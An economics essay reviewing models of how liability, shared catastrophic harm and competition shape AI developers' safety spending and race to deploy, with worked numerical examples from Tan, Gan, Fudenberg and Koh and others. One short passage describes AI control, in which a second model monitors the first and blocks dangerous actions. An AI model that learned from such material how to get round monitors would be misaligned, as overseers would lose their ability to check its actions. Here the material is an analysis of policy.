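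In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Cristian Trout applies similar reasoning to AI. He treats safety research as a public good and proposes that the government match developers' contributions to research projects, with a larger supplement for projects that attract more contributors. He argues that such funding is easier to organize if developers are held responsible for the harm, because a few developers would have to cooperate instead of countless potential victims. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), he argues that developers also do too little safety research because they must pay large fixed costs before they see any benefit. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, but his argument about research that benefits rivals is standard economics and does not depend on insurance.

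### Does liability lead companies to invent safer methods?

So far, the price cut has come from research that somebody decided to do. A developer's θ also affects whether it tries to invent cheaper precautions. *The development of care technology under liability law* (Endres and Bertram, 2006) was among the first studies of how liability affects such inventions. That paper and several later ones deal mainly with pollution.

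Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Punishing Robots*, give a simple model of the decision and discuss its relevance to AI. A company chooses a research effort x, which is also its chance of success, at a cost of x²/2. Its best choice is

x = (b_N − b_O) + (r_O − r_N)L,

where b is the profit from a technology before liability, r is the chance that it injures someone, and L is what the company expects to pay per injury. N stands for the new technology and O for the old one. Suppose the new technology is no more profitable but lowers the chance of injury by 10 percentage points. If L is 5, the company makes enough effort to have a 50 percent chance of success. If L is 1, the chance is 10 percent, and if L is 0, the company does not try. Liability has the opposite effect on inventions that are riskier than the technology they replace.

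Medical devices provide some evidence that demand for safety depends on who pays for harm. Galasso and Luo found that when a US state capped the noneconomic damages that patients could win, medical device patenting fell by 15 percent on average. The fall was largest in fields where doctors faced the most malpractice claims. Galasso and Luo argue that doctors with less to fear from lawsuits wanted fewer devices that would help them avoid injuries. The caps did not seem to affect patents of the highest quality, so the loss to patients may have been proportionally smaller than the fall in patenting. But malpractice claims are common enough for doctors to learn how much carelessness can cost them, and AI developers have no such experience of catastrophes.

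Liability can also discourage useful inventions when it falls on a company that has little to gain from the sale. After the jaw implant maker Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied its raw material. DuPont won every case, but this took ten years and cost over $40 million. Its revenue from the implants had been only a few thousand dollars. Other suppliers became afraid to sell to implant makers, and Galasso and Luo found that implant patents fell substantially over the following five years.

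The legal rule matters as well as the amount at stake. Under a *negligence* rule, an injurer pays only if it took less care than the courts require. Suppose a court requires the level of safety that is best for society, which in the four-share illustration is 50 percent at the old price. Meeting that standard costs the developer 25 units. If the standard stays at 50 percent after the price cut, the developer saves 6.3 units and risk does not change. If the court raises the standard to 67 percent, the new best level, the developer's cost rises to 33.3 units. The developer is then 8.3 units worse off and would prefer that the invention had never been made, even though it makes society 8.3 units better off.

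*The Monopolistic Polluter under Environmental Liability Law* (Endres and Friehe, 2011) finds a similar problem. A firm that obeys a negligence standard mainly cares about how an invention would change the standard, and it may have no incentive to develop a cleaner production process. Shavell (2008) points out that courts could avoid the problem only by including research in the standard, which would be difficult. In *Strategic R&D Investment Under Liability Law*, Endres and Friehe add that when two firms compete, the incentive under negligence depends on when the policymaker sets the standard and whether the standard differs between firms.

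A higher θ does not always lead to more safety research. Endres and Friehe (2011) show in *R&D and Abatement Under Environmental Liability Law* that polluters who pay less than the full cost of their harm may invest too much in pollution control research, depending on the kind of technology. This could happen with an invention that makes only modest precautions cheaper. A fully liable firm would already take stronger precautions and have little use for the invention, but a partly liable firm would use it.

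The effect of liability on safety can also change over time. *Smart Products* (Dawid and Muehlheusser, 2020) finds, in a model calibrated to the US car market, that strict liability makes self-driving cars safer in the long term but reduces early investment in safety and slows their adoption. The early years may matter most if an AI catastrophe could happen soon.

### Safety that developers must buy and safety that comes free

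The two positions differ most when the developer bears none of the harm (θ = 0). In the hard-boundary illustration, the developer stays at the performance boundary, and a safety breakthrough reduces risk by the full 25 percent. In the four-share illustration, the developer buys no safety, and risk stays the same. The results differ because the breakthrough comes free with the technology in the first illustration, while the developer has to pay for safety in the second.

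Economists make a similar distinction for pollution. An *end-of-pipe* technology, such as a chimney scrubber, removes pollution after a factory has produced it, and the factory pays for each unit removed. An *integrated* technology changes the production process so that each unit of output causes less pollution. Endres and Friehe's model includes both, and in it a monopolist without liability would produce the quantity that brings in the most revenue and clean up no pollution. A cheaper scrubber would therefore not reduce pollution, but a process that emitted a quarter less per unit would cut it by a quarter.

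The same model includes a form of risk compensation. When the production process becomes cleaner, the socially best level of output rises, so total emissions before any scrubbing may go up or down. But a firm without liability would not pay to develop the cleaner process. An integrated technology therefore helps at θ = 0 only if somebody else develops it and using it costs the firm nothing extra.

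An AI safety breakthrough may not meet the second condition. The one in Modeling Cooperation's puzzle reduces performance slightly, and a developer with θ = 0 has no reason to accept even a small loss. Suppose that, in the hard-boundary illustration, using the breakthrough reduces a developer's payoff by 1 unit, a tenth of the value of full performance. At the boundary, the breakthrough prevents 5 units of expected harm, of which the developer counts 5θ, so it uses the breakthrough only if θ is at least 0.2. But if θ is above about 0.29, the developer then pushes performance so far that risk rises, so the breakthrough reduces risk only when θ is between 0.2 and about 0.29.

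If adopting the breakthrough costs 0.1 units, risk falls for all developers with θ between 0.02 and 0.29. If adoption costs nothing, the range starts at 0, and if it costs more than about 1.3 units, no developer would adopt the breakthrough. Each position is right about one limit of this range. Developers below it do not adopt the breakthrough, and those above it either do not adopt it or give up all of the added safety for performance. A gradual performance boundary or a different risk curve would change the range, but a cost of adoption would still exclude developers with the lowest θ.

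### Which kinds of safety work developers must buy

Testing before release clearly fits the purchase model, because a developer pays for it again with every system. Better tools make testing cheaper, but a developer with a low θ may respond by testing slightly more or by finishing sooner.

Monitoring a system in use is the closest equivalent to a scrubber. A developer can have a second AI model check the first one's actions and stop the dangerous ones. The developer then pays for the extra computing power as long as the system runs. This is one method of *AI control*, which aims to keep AI systems from causing harm even if they try to. Redwood Research argues that outsiders can evaluate control more reliably than alignment, meaning whether a system has the intended goals. That makes control a better candidate for a legal requirement, which could lead even a developer with a low θ to pay for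 it.

Some training methods are nearly free. Reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a model more useful as well as more reliable, so a developer would want it even if θ were 0. Trager and colleagues' argument applies to methods like this. Other methods make a model safer but less useful, and developers will use them only if they are willing to accept that loss. Gan's model includes both safety learning that is free and safety learning that a company pays for.

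A developer has its own reasons to pay for protection against model theft. A thief who copies the model takes a valuable asset, so part of the loss is developer-only harm. The developer's θ may therefore be much higher for theft than for an accident that mainly hurts the public. Cheaper security could be worth funding even if the developer would ignore cheaper monitoring, although the developer is also more likely to pay for security research on its own.

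## The case that harm shared by all competitors does not slow a race

In accident law, an injurer that holds back avoids the accident, but a developer that holds back in a race to build a dangerous technology may still suffer the catastrophe because a rival goes ahead. David Tan's argument about shared harm starts from this difference. Tan's model, which appeared in December 2025 and was revised in May 2026, describes two states racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Tan has the United States and China in mind, but the mathematics would be the same for two companies.

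### Why the disaster drops out

Tan's model is a *preemption game*, in which each player decides when to act and may gain by acting first. The developer that deploys first is the leader, and the other is the follower. Their payoffs depend on five quantities:

- V is the value of AGI when the leader deploys it. It varies unpredictably over time.
- π is the probability that the system is safe. It rises with the time spent on safety research before deployment.
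- S is the follower's share of V, which is 0 if the winner takes everything.
- I is the investment that the leader sinks into deployment.
- D is the loss that each developer suffers if the system is unsafe.

The leader's payoff is

L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the follower's is

F = SπV − (1 − π)D.

Each developer would rather lead than follow if L is greater than F. Subtracting one from the other gives

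L − F = (1 − 2S)πV − I.

The disaster term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels. Developers are indifferent between leading and following when L = F, which happens at

V = I/((1 − 2S)π).

This is the deployment threshold. Once V passes it, each developer wants to deploy before the other does.

Suppose S = 0, I = 10, D = 1,000 and π = 0.90. These invented numbers put the threshold at 11.1. If V is 50, the leader expects to gain 45 from the technology but lose 100 from the disaster and 10 from the investment, for a net loss of 65. The follower expects to lose 100. The leader therefore expects a loss from deploying, but it is still 35 units better than letting the rival deploy. If the disaster were ten times as large, the expected losses would be 965 and 1,000, and the difference would still be 35.

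In this example, each of the two developers loses 1,000 in a catastrophe and counts only its own loss. That is half of the 2,000 total, so the private share θ is one half. Both still deploy exactly when they would if θ were 0. Tan notes that the cancellation also holds with more than two players.

### The suicide region

A developer with no rival would deploy only if L were above zero, since its alternative would be no deployment at all. That requires V to exceed

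(I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π),

which is 122 with the same numbers. Tan calls this the survival threshold and calls the range between the two thresholds, here from 11.1 to 122, the "suicide region". Inside it, a developer deploys even though it would expect to do better if nobody deployed.

A larger disaster widens the region because D raises only the upper threshold. If D doubles to 2,000, the region runs from 11.1 to 233. Developers still deploy at the same value of V, no sooner than before, but the deployment is a worse bet, and V would have to rise much further before it became a good one.

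Tan's condition for the region to exist includes V, although neither threshold depends on V. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, derives the condition directly from the two thresholds:

D > IS/((1 − 2S)(1 − π)).

If the winner takes everything, the right-hand side is zero, so the region exists whenever there is any chance of disaster. Safety progress can then shrink the region but never eliminate it. If the follower instead gets 40 percent of the value, the region disappears once π reaches 98 percent.

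Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model, in which firms divide their resources between speed and safety. When the market is larger than a critical size, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. This kind of race therefore does not depend on Tan's particular payoffs.

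Tan contrasts the AGI race with nuclear deterrence. A state considering a first strike has a probability π of destroying its enemy's arsenal and suffers D if it fails. If it waits, it survives under the status quo, which is worth about zero. The threshold for striking is then (I + (1 − π)D)/π, which is 122 with the numbers above and rises with D. Greater potential destruction therefore strengthens deterrence against a nuclear strike, but not against racing to AGI. In January 2026, the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a plain-language version of this argument that describes mutual destruction in the AGI race as a "baseline condition" and no longer a deterrent.

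The contrast depends heavily on what each state expects its rival to do. A nuclear state that waits can expect not to be attacked, because its enemy fears retaliation, whereas a state that waits in the AGI race can expect its rival to deploy. If the nuclear state also expected an imminent attack, the payoff from waiting would no longer be zero, and it too might have a reason to move first.

Tan also predicts that a "warning shot" (a serious but survivable AI disaster) would not slow the race by itself. It might convince developers that D is larger than they thought, but D does not affect the threshold. It might also lower their estimate of π, but this would raise the threshold only slightly, from 11.1 to 16.7 if π fell from 0.90 to 0.60. A warning shot could still help if it led governments to change the payoffs, for example by imposing liability.

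### The same race under three kinds of harm

Tan considers only industry-wide harm, but the same notation can describe the other two kinds. If the harm is developer-only, the follower's payoff has no disaster term, and the threshold becomes (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − 2S)π). If it is outside harm, neither payoff has a disaster term, and the threshold is the same as Tan's. The table shows the effect of raising π from 0.90 to 0.95 for both developers. The last column shows what those five percentage points are worth to a developer about to deploy at the old threshold.

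| Kind of harm | Threshold at π = 0.90 | Threshold at π = 0.95 | Value of the added safety to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-only | 122 | 63 | 56 |
| Industry-wide | 11.1 | 10.5 | 51 |
| Outside | 11.1 | 10.5 | 0.6 |

When only the developer bears the harm, the danger is its main reason to wait. Halving the risk removes about half of that reason, so the threshold falls by almost half and the developer deploys much sooner. When all competitors share the harm, the danger does not delay deployment. Halving the risk still lowers the threshold slightly, but only because a safer system is more likely to deliver its value.

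Earlier deployment leaves less time for research, which cancels some of the added safety. Tan's formula for safety is π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the number of years of research and λ is the speed of learning. Suppose V doubles every year and, under each kind of harm, starts at a level that leads to deployment after five years with a 10 percent risk. A breakthrough then makes learning 30 percent faster, which would cut the risk to 5 percent if the deployment date stayed the same. Under developer-only harm, deployment comes about six months sooner and the risk is 6.9 percent, which cancels more than a third of the gain. Under industry-wide or outside harm, deployment comes about four weeks sooner and the risk is 5.2 percent.

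This is consistent with Modeling Cooperation's argument about developers that have little caution to give up. But developer-only harm is still safer. If V started at the same level under all three kinds of harm, a developer that bore the harm alone would wait about two years longer than one in a race with shared harm. Its risk would be 3.7 percent before the breakthrough and 2.1 percent after it, compared with 10 and 5.2 percent under shared harm.

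Tan's result is limited because the disaster cancels out of the decision about when to deploy, but not out of the decision about how safe to make the system. The last column of the table shows that a developer that is going to deploy anyway would pay up to 51 units for the added safety under industry-wide harm, provided that it caused no delay, but only 0.6 under outside harm. Shared harm could make developers eager to buy safety tools that work quickly, even while they remain unwilling to spend months on testing. Tan takes the speed of safety learning as given and leaves the choice of safety investment to companion work.

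Cheaper safety does less good if the research behind it also makes systems more capable. Kapelko points out that V then grows faster and reaches the threshold sooner, which leaves less time for safety work.

The kinds of harm also differ in whether developers would want a binding agreement to wait. Under industry-wide harm, the leader and the follower each have an expected loss of 100 at the threshold of 11.1. Both would be better off if neither deployed, so both have a reason to accept an enforceable limit. Under outside harm, their expected payoffs at the threshold are zero. They might still agree to wait for a more valuable product, but not because of the harm to the public. Under developer-only harm, a developer can avoid the disaster without its rival's agreement by not deploying.

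Some AI executives have said they would favor a pause if every competitor paused too, as one would expect of people who face industry-wide harm. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support such a pause. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that he replied "I think so". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to achieve. Amodei called publicly for slower development in September 2026, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes that Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon voiced support. An executive risks little by endorsing a pause that seems unlikely to happen, so these statements are only modest evidence of what the executives' companies would do.

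### How much private liability would close the gap

The three kinds of harm are special cases of a more general rule. If a disaster costs the leader D₁ and the follower D₂, the threshold is

(I + (1 − π)(D₁ − D₂))/((1 − 2S)π).

Only the difference between the leader's loss and the follower's loss affects timing. A disaster in which the leader loses 1,000 and the follower loses 900 would raise the threshold from 11.1 to 22.2, and so would one in which the leader loses 100 and the follower loses nothing.

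Tan's first remedy creates such a difference by making the leader alone liable for an additional amount, D_private. To decide how large it should be, Tan compares the race with the choice of a social planner who cares about both developers equally. The planner adds the two payoffs together and so counts the disaster twice:

W = πV − 2(1 − π)D − I.

W is positive only when V exceeds (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π, which is 233 with the same numbers. Even a developer that counted all of its own expected losses and had no rival to fear would deploy too early, at a V of 122, because it would ignore the other developer's losses.

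Tan treats 233 as the socially optimal threshold, but it is better understood as a minimum, the point at which deploying becomes better than never deploying. A planner who could wait for π and V to rise further would often do so. Tan leaves the value of the option to wait to future research.

With S = 0, liability raises the deployment threshold to (I + (1 − π)D_private)/π. This reaches the planner's threshold when D_private equals 2D, and Tan says this eliminates the suicide region. But Tan originally defined the region by the leader's own break-even point, and the required liability depends on which of the two thresholds defines it.

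| Private liability | Deployment threshold | Leader's break-even without liability | Leader's break-even with liability | Planner's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1 | 122 | 122 | 233 |
| 1,000 (D) | 122 | 122 | 233 | 233 |
| 2,000 (2D) | 233 | 122 | 344 | 233 |

A liability of D is enough to close the original region, between 11.1 and 122. A liability of 2D closes the gap between the race's threshold and the planner's. If the leader's break-even point includes the liability, the region never closes when S = 0, because each increase in liability raises both of the region's thresholds by the same amount. At 2D, each developer still expects to lose 100 units when one of them deploys. Whoever receives the liability payment expects to receive 200, so the total is zero, as the planner requires.

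The planner's threshold is the most useful standard for policy, and by that standard a liability of 2D is correct, because there are two developers and each would lose D. With five such developers, the liability would have to be 5D, plus any harm to the public. The leader must face this total on top of its own loss, because a loss that every rival shares does not affect the timing.

Tan acknowledges that no company could post 2D as collateral for a global catastrophe. Tan sees the mechanism as most useful for severe but survivable disasters and argues that partial liability would still help. With the same numbers, every 100 units of liability raise the threshold by 11.1.

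Tan proposes that developers post the money before deployment, since nobody might be left to collect it after the worst disasters. They would forfeit it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong. This rule does not quite match the formula, in which the leader pays only with probability 1 − π. If forfeiture were certain, a deposit of 200 units, a tenth of 2D, would raise the threshold for uncertified deployment to 233. That makes the proposal look more practical than Tan's headline figure, at least if the certificates are reliable.

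Tan's other remedy is to share the prize. Under a *windfall clause*, an agreement to redistribute extraordinary profits from AI, the follower would receive part of the leader's gains. The deployment threshold reaches the planner's only if the follower receives almost half of the value (S of about 0.48). The leader's break-even threshold is then also 233, so the suicide region closes by both definitions. Unlike liability, a shared prize also reduces the fear of coming second.

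The two remedies can work together. If the follower received 20 percent, the liability needed to reach the planner's threshold would fall from 2,000 to 1,160.

### A developer that thinks itself safer

The cancellation requires the probability of disaster to be the same whoever deploys. Tan also considers a developer that believes its own system would be safe with probability π_self and its rival's with the lower probability π_rival. In a winner-takes-all race,

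L − F = π_self V − I + (π_self − π_rival)D.

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium, the benefit of preventing a less careful rival from deploying. If a developer puts its own probability of safety at 0.90 and its rival's at 0.89, the premium is 10 units, which is enough to cancel the whole investment cost. The developer would then deploy as soon as the technology had any value. The disaster affects the decision again, but in the wrong direction, because a developer that expected a larger disaster would be more eager to deploy first.

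Two developers can each believe they are the safer one, although at least one must be wrong. The premium treats both probabilities as fixed, but even the safer developer has less time for safety research if it deploys years earlier to beat a careless rival. Its system could then be more dangerous than the rival's would have been later.

The effect also works in reverse. A developer that estimates its own probability of safety at 0.90 and its rival's at 0.95 would not deploy until V reached 67, so a developer that doubts its own safety would hold back even in a winner-takes-all race.

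So where the main danger is haste, releasing a safety method to only one developer could make things worse. If both developers receive a method that raises π from 0.90 to 0.95, the threshold falls only to 10.5. If one developer keeps the method to itself, it gains a saviour premium of 50 and wants to deploy immediately. Modeling Cooperation lists helping only the leader as one way to reduce risk, but its argument is about how much safety companies trade for performance, not how soon they deploy.

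Anthropic has publicly made an argument of this kind. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks, committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the main justification for the change in version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, was that the level of catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do. In the policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, which could result in "a world that is less safe". The company adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

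Anthropic's argument relies on the beliefs that others would continue and that they would be less careful. It shows that at least one leading developer reasons much as Tan describes. It is weaker evidence that the reasoning is correct, because a company that wants to keep developing AI has an interest in believing it.

### Will somebody deploy?

Tan's result depends most of all on the assumption that if one developer waits, its rival will deploy. Suppose again that V is 50. If the rival is going to deploy, a developer should deploy first, because it loses 65 that way and 100 by waiting. If the rival is going to wait, the developer still loses 65 by deploying but loses nothing by waiting. Throughout the suicide region, a developer wants to deploy only because it expects its rival to.

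Trust is hard to maintain if V keeps rising. Suppose both developers plan to wait until V reaches 122, where the leader breaks even. Each has a 50 percent chance of coming second and losing 100, so expects to lose 50. By deploying at 110 instead, a developer would lose only 11. Its rival can reason the same way and plan to deploy at 100, and the value of V at which they plan to deploy keeps falling until it reaches 11.1, where leading is no better than following. Tan's prediction is therefore quite plausible for developers that cannot stop one another and expect the technology to become worth deploying eventually.

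Reliable monitoring could interrupt this process. Tan expects the leader to ignore the race and wait for the survival threshold if inspections show that the rival is years away from being able to deploy. But monitoring could also cause a rush near the end, because a developer that learned its rival was about to deploy might release an unsafe system first. Tan therefore recommends combining verification with a shared prize.

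Other models allow developers to stop or slow down in response to one another, or let the danger depend on how they develop the technology. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), for example, assumes that one of two countries is certain to build AGI, but that the shared cost arises only if at least one of them cuts back on risk mitigation to go faster. A large enough shared cost then makes mutual restraint stable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) even finds levels of shared cost at which a state would pause while its rival raced. Fudenberg and Koh and Gan also let a common danger influence how far or how fast developers go.

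## Do shared losses restrain competing developers?

In Tan's race, waiting doesn't protect a developer from the shared disaster. But if each developer's research adds its own danger, a developer that slows down removes some of the danger even when its rivals carry on. Industry-wide harm then gives it a reason to hold back, and whether it does depends on how strong that reason is compared with the incentive to win the contest prize.

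### What a month of delay must achieve

Gan models three AI labs during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to put into capability research. More research ends the period sooner but leaves less time to learn about safety before each new level of capability. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three would have gained. Leaving aside harm to the public, each lab's private share (θ) is therefore one third.

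Gan asks how much a month of delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept the delay. Gan measures the danger as cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe over the whole period. A cumulative hazard of 0.12, or 12 percent, means the probability of catastrophe is about 11 percent.

Suppose first that a common rule sets one pace for all three labs, so that delay only postpones their reward. Gan assumes a discount rate of 3 percent a year, so a reward that arrives a month later is worth 0.25 percent less. The labs would jointly accept a month's delay if it lowered cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percent.

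If each lab chooses its own pace but a lottery awards the prize, arriving first brings no advantage. A lab still loses 0.25 percent of its stake for each month of delay. The danger removed by the delay threatened three equal stakes, but the lab counts only its own. The delay must therefore remove three times as much hazard, or 0.75 percent, for the lab to choose it.

In a real race, delay also lowers a lab's chance of winning. Gan assumes that the prize makes up half of the industry's total value. A lab level with its two rivals has a one-in-three chance of winning, and half of its expected stake depends on that chance. A month of delay lowers the chance by about 1.7 percentage points, which reduces the lab's stake by 2.5 percent. With discounting, the loss is 2.75 percent. Since the lab counts only a third of the hazard it removes, the delay must remove three times 2.75 percent, or about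 8.3 percent, to be worthwhile to the lab.

For N labs, the general formula is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where r is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of the industry's value, and κ measures how much a head start helps. With Gan's κ of 0.075, a lead of one year multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

Each lab slows down until another month of delay would remove less hazard than its hurdle requires. The results differ enormously:

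| Who counts what | Hurdle per month | Computing power for research | Takeoff period | Catastrophe risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing labs that count all the hazard they add | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 37 months follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates, and the other figures are Gan's own. The research shares fall so much because computing power keeps doubling every six months. A lab that cuts its research share from 50 to 25 percent delays the end of the period by only about four months.

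### Why the order matters

A common rule lowers the risk by 69 percentage points compared with racing. If Gan removes the contest first, the risk falls from 75 to 12 percent, so the contest seems to account for 91 percent of the reduction. If Gan first makes each lab count all the hazard it adds, the risk falls from 75 to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for the remaining 39 percent of the reduction. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65 percent.

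The order matters because the two forces multiply. The contest alone adds 2.5 percent to the loss from a month's delay. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard needs three times that much in return, so the contest adds 7.5 percent to the benefit it requires before it will delay. Removing either force also removes much of the other's effect, so no single percentage measures how much of the danger comes from the contest.

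The inputs are mostly assumptions. The 18 months, the 75 percent risk and the number of labs come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing labs put half of their computing power into research and chooses κ so that the model produces that share. The 8.3 percent is therefore the competitive pressure that would have to exist for labs facing these dangers to race that fast, not a measurement of the pressure in the AI industry.

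The contest explains less of the racing when the starting risk is lower. If full-speed development carries a 25 percent risk, the racing hurdle is 1.7 percent a month, and a common rule cuts the risk to 3.8 percent. The contest then explains 69 percent of the gap if Gan removes the contest first, 20 percent if second, and 44 percent on average. Below a risk of about 12 percent, discounting and the uncounted hazard would be enough in the model to make labs go at full speed without a contest.

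### A larger private share

Gan's racing labs have a θ of one third or count all of the hazard they add, but the same reasoning gives a hurdle for any other value. A month of delay costs a racing lab 2.75 percent of its stake, so the delay must remove 2.75/θ percent of hazard. Gan's checks on other inputs show how much research and risk go with several of these hurdles. Combining them gives an illustration of how θ would change the race:

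| Private share θ | Hurdle per month | Computing power for research | Catastrophe risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no delay is worth it | 95% (the maximum) | 81% |
| 0.31 | 8.9% | 75% | 79% |
| 0.33 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| 0.40 | 6.8% | 25% | 66% |
| 0.61 | 4.5% | 8.4% | 49% |
| 1 | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |

Sharing the loss with two rivals restrains the labs only slightly. Labs that each count a third of the loss would run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 81 percent for labs that ignore it entirely. When θ, the share of the loss each lab counts, is below about 0.26, the labs put as much computing power into research as the model allows, so raising θ within that range would not change the risk. Raising it from 0.33 to 0.61 would lower the risk by 26 percentage points.

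The exact values depend on Gan's assumption that labs with a θ of one third devote half their computing power to research. If competition were weaker, a smaller θ would restrain them. The general pattern is more reliable, because a lab already at its limit will not slow down at all until it faces a large enough loss.

### What safety progress achieves in a race

Safety progress in Gan's model means a higher yield, so the labs learn more from each month of safety research. Every lab gets this improvement for free. If the yield rises by 25 percent and the labs keep their old pace, the risk falls from 75 to 63 percent. But the labs respond by raising their research share from 50 to 61 percent, so the risk falls only to 66 percent. This risk compensation cancels about a quarter of the gain, and between 26 and 34 percent of it for the larger improvements that Gan tests. If the yield doubles, the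 labs reach the maximum research share and the risk falls to 44 percent, compared with 32 percent at the old pace.

These results lie between the two extremes Modeling Cooperation describes, in which companies cancel either all of a safety improvement or none of it. The labs speed up because there is less hazard left to remove by waiting. They stop speeding up when they reach the maximum research share, which acts like the performance boundary.

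The same improvement removes far fewer percentage points of risk when the labs are already careful. The risk falls from 5.8 to 4.9 percent under the common rule, and from 11.8 to 9.9 percent without the contest. In proportion, though, the careful labs' risk falls slightly more, by about 16 percent compared with 12 percent for the racing labs.

Safety progress also makes waiting worthwhile. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, a month of delay would only expose the world to dangerous systems for longer, and even a common rule would not slow the labs down. At three quarters of Gan's baseline yield, racing labs already use the maximum research share, and the risk is 89 percent.

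Gan fixes the share of computing power that each lab devotes to safety research at 5 percent, so the model cannot show whether a lab would do more safety research if it were cheaper. It can show the effect of requiring every lab to do more. When safety research takes 25 percent of computing power, racing labs raise their capability research to 75 percent, leaving none for customers. The risk is then 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if a common rule also set their pace.

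Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord has no penalties and does not limit the speed of development. Gan concludes that its audits could reduce risk by increasing safety work, but that each lab would still gain as much from speeding up. This conclusion depends on the model's assumption that audits don't affect how fast a company develops AI. If a bad audit delayed a release, it would also slow the race.

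### When firms can answer each other

In Gan's model, each lab chooses a research share once and keeps it, so no lab can slow down on condition that the others do. Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh allow such conditional slowing in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Each of their two firms can see the other's progress and can change its speed at any moment, to anything between a complete pause and full speed. The safety threshold rises at a fixed rate g, which is a fraction of full speed. The shared disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is above the threshold.

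Each firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability rises. In the simplest version, the hazard rate is a constant λ whenever the leading firm is above the threshold. Profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) if both firms race than if both keep pace with the threshold, so racing together is better for them only if λ is less than (1 − g)(α − β).

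A firm that leads a rival bent on racing faces a different choice. It can wait at the threshold and stay safe until its rival catches up, but the rival's progress will reduce its profit either way. The leader gives up the full (1 − g)α of its own growth, so it waits only if λ is greater than that. This leaves three cases:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
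- If λ is between the two cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at all times is not.

The same cutoffs apply when the hazard grows with distance above the threshold, except that Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing equally valuable.

In one example, α is 2, β is 1, g is one half and the discount rate is 3, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. The effective hazard is 0.9, which puts the firms in the middle case. For each unit of initial profit, two firms that are level would earn 0.40 by pacing together and about 0.34 by racing. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns slightly less than it would by racing too, and neither firm can bring about joint pacing by slowing down alone.

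Shared losses can therefore restrain competitors, but only if each expects the other to respond. Fudenberg and Koh do not estimate the hazard or the profit rates for real AI firms. In the middle case, their model also does not determine which equilibrium the firms will reach.

### Faster safety progress and the pace of the race

A faster-rising threshold makes pacing more attractive because the firms give up less growth by pacing. Suppose λ is constant at 0.9 and the profit rates stay as in the example. Permanent pacing is not an equilibrium if g is below 0.1, both patterns are possible if g is between 0.1 and 0.55, and only pacing is possible if g is above 0.55.

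Firms that race are already moving at full speed, so faster safety progress (a higher g) lowers their risk and they can't offset the gain by speeding up. A breakthrough has the same effect for companies at the performance boundary. Firms that pace use all of the safety progress to build more capable systems, but their risk stays at zero. Risk falls most if faster safety progress leads firms to switch from racing to pacing.

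Fudenberg and Koh also show that faster safety progress does not always end the race. If the hazard rate grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances at almost full speed. A racing firm then moves away from the threshold very slowly, so racing adds little profit but also little danger. With the same profit and discount rates, racing remains an equilibrium however close g comes to 1 if each unit of distance adds less than 4 to the hazard rate. If each unit adds less than 2, permanent pacing is not an equilibrium.

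In the main analysis, a disaster costs the firms only their own future profits. According to a footnote, firms that counted any of society's losses would find pacing easier to sustain and would be less likely to be in the range where they always race. In an illustration with a constant hazard, pacing pays better than racing only if the hazard is above 0.5. If a disaster also imposed on each firm a penalty equal to the whole value of its future profits from pacing, that threshold would fall to 0.25. Raising θ can therefore help competitors cooperate, as well as make each of them more careful on its own.

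Secrecy makes cooperation harder. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that can hide a new model until they deploy it, as AI companies often do. A firm can then race for a while and gain a lasting lead before its rival finds out. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers from the example, pacing breaks down if the rival takes more than about 0.6 units of time to find out, which is long enough for a cheating firm to get 0.3 units of capability ahead. If the hazard is at or above the upper cutoff, pacing is possible however long the rival takes.

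Outside evaluators who work inside a company and report on its unreleased models could shorten the lag. In this model, they help by assuring each firm that the other is not secretly racing, even if they don't make any system safer.

### The number of firms and their stake in survival

A developer that expects little from the future has little to lose in a catastrophe. Each additional competitor reduces both a developer's chance of winning and its share of the total loss.

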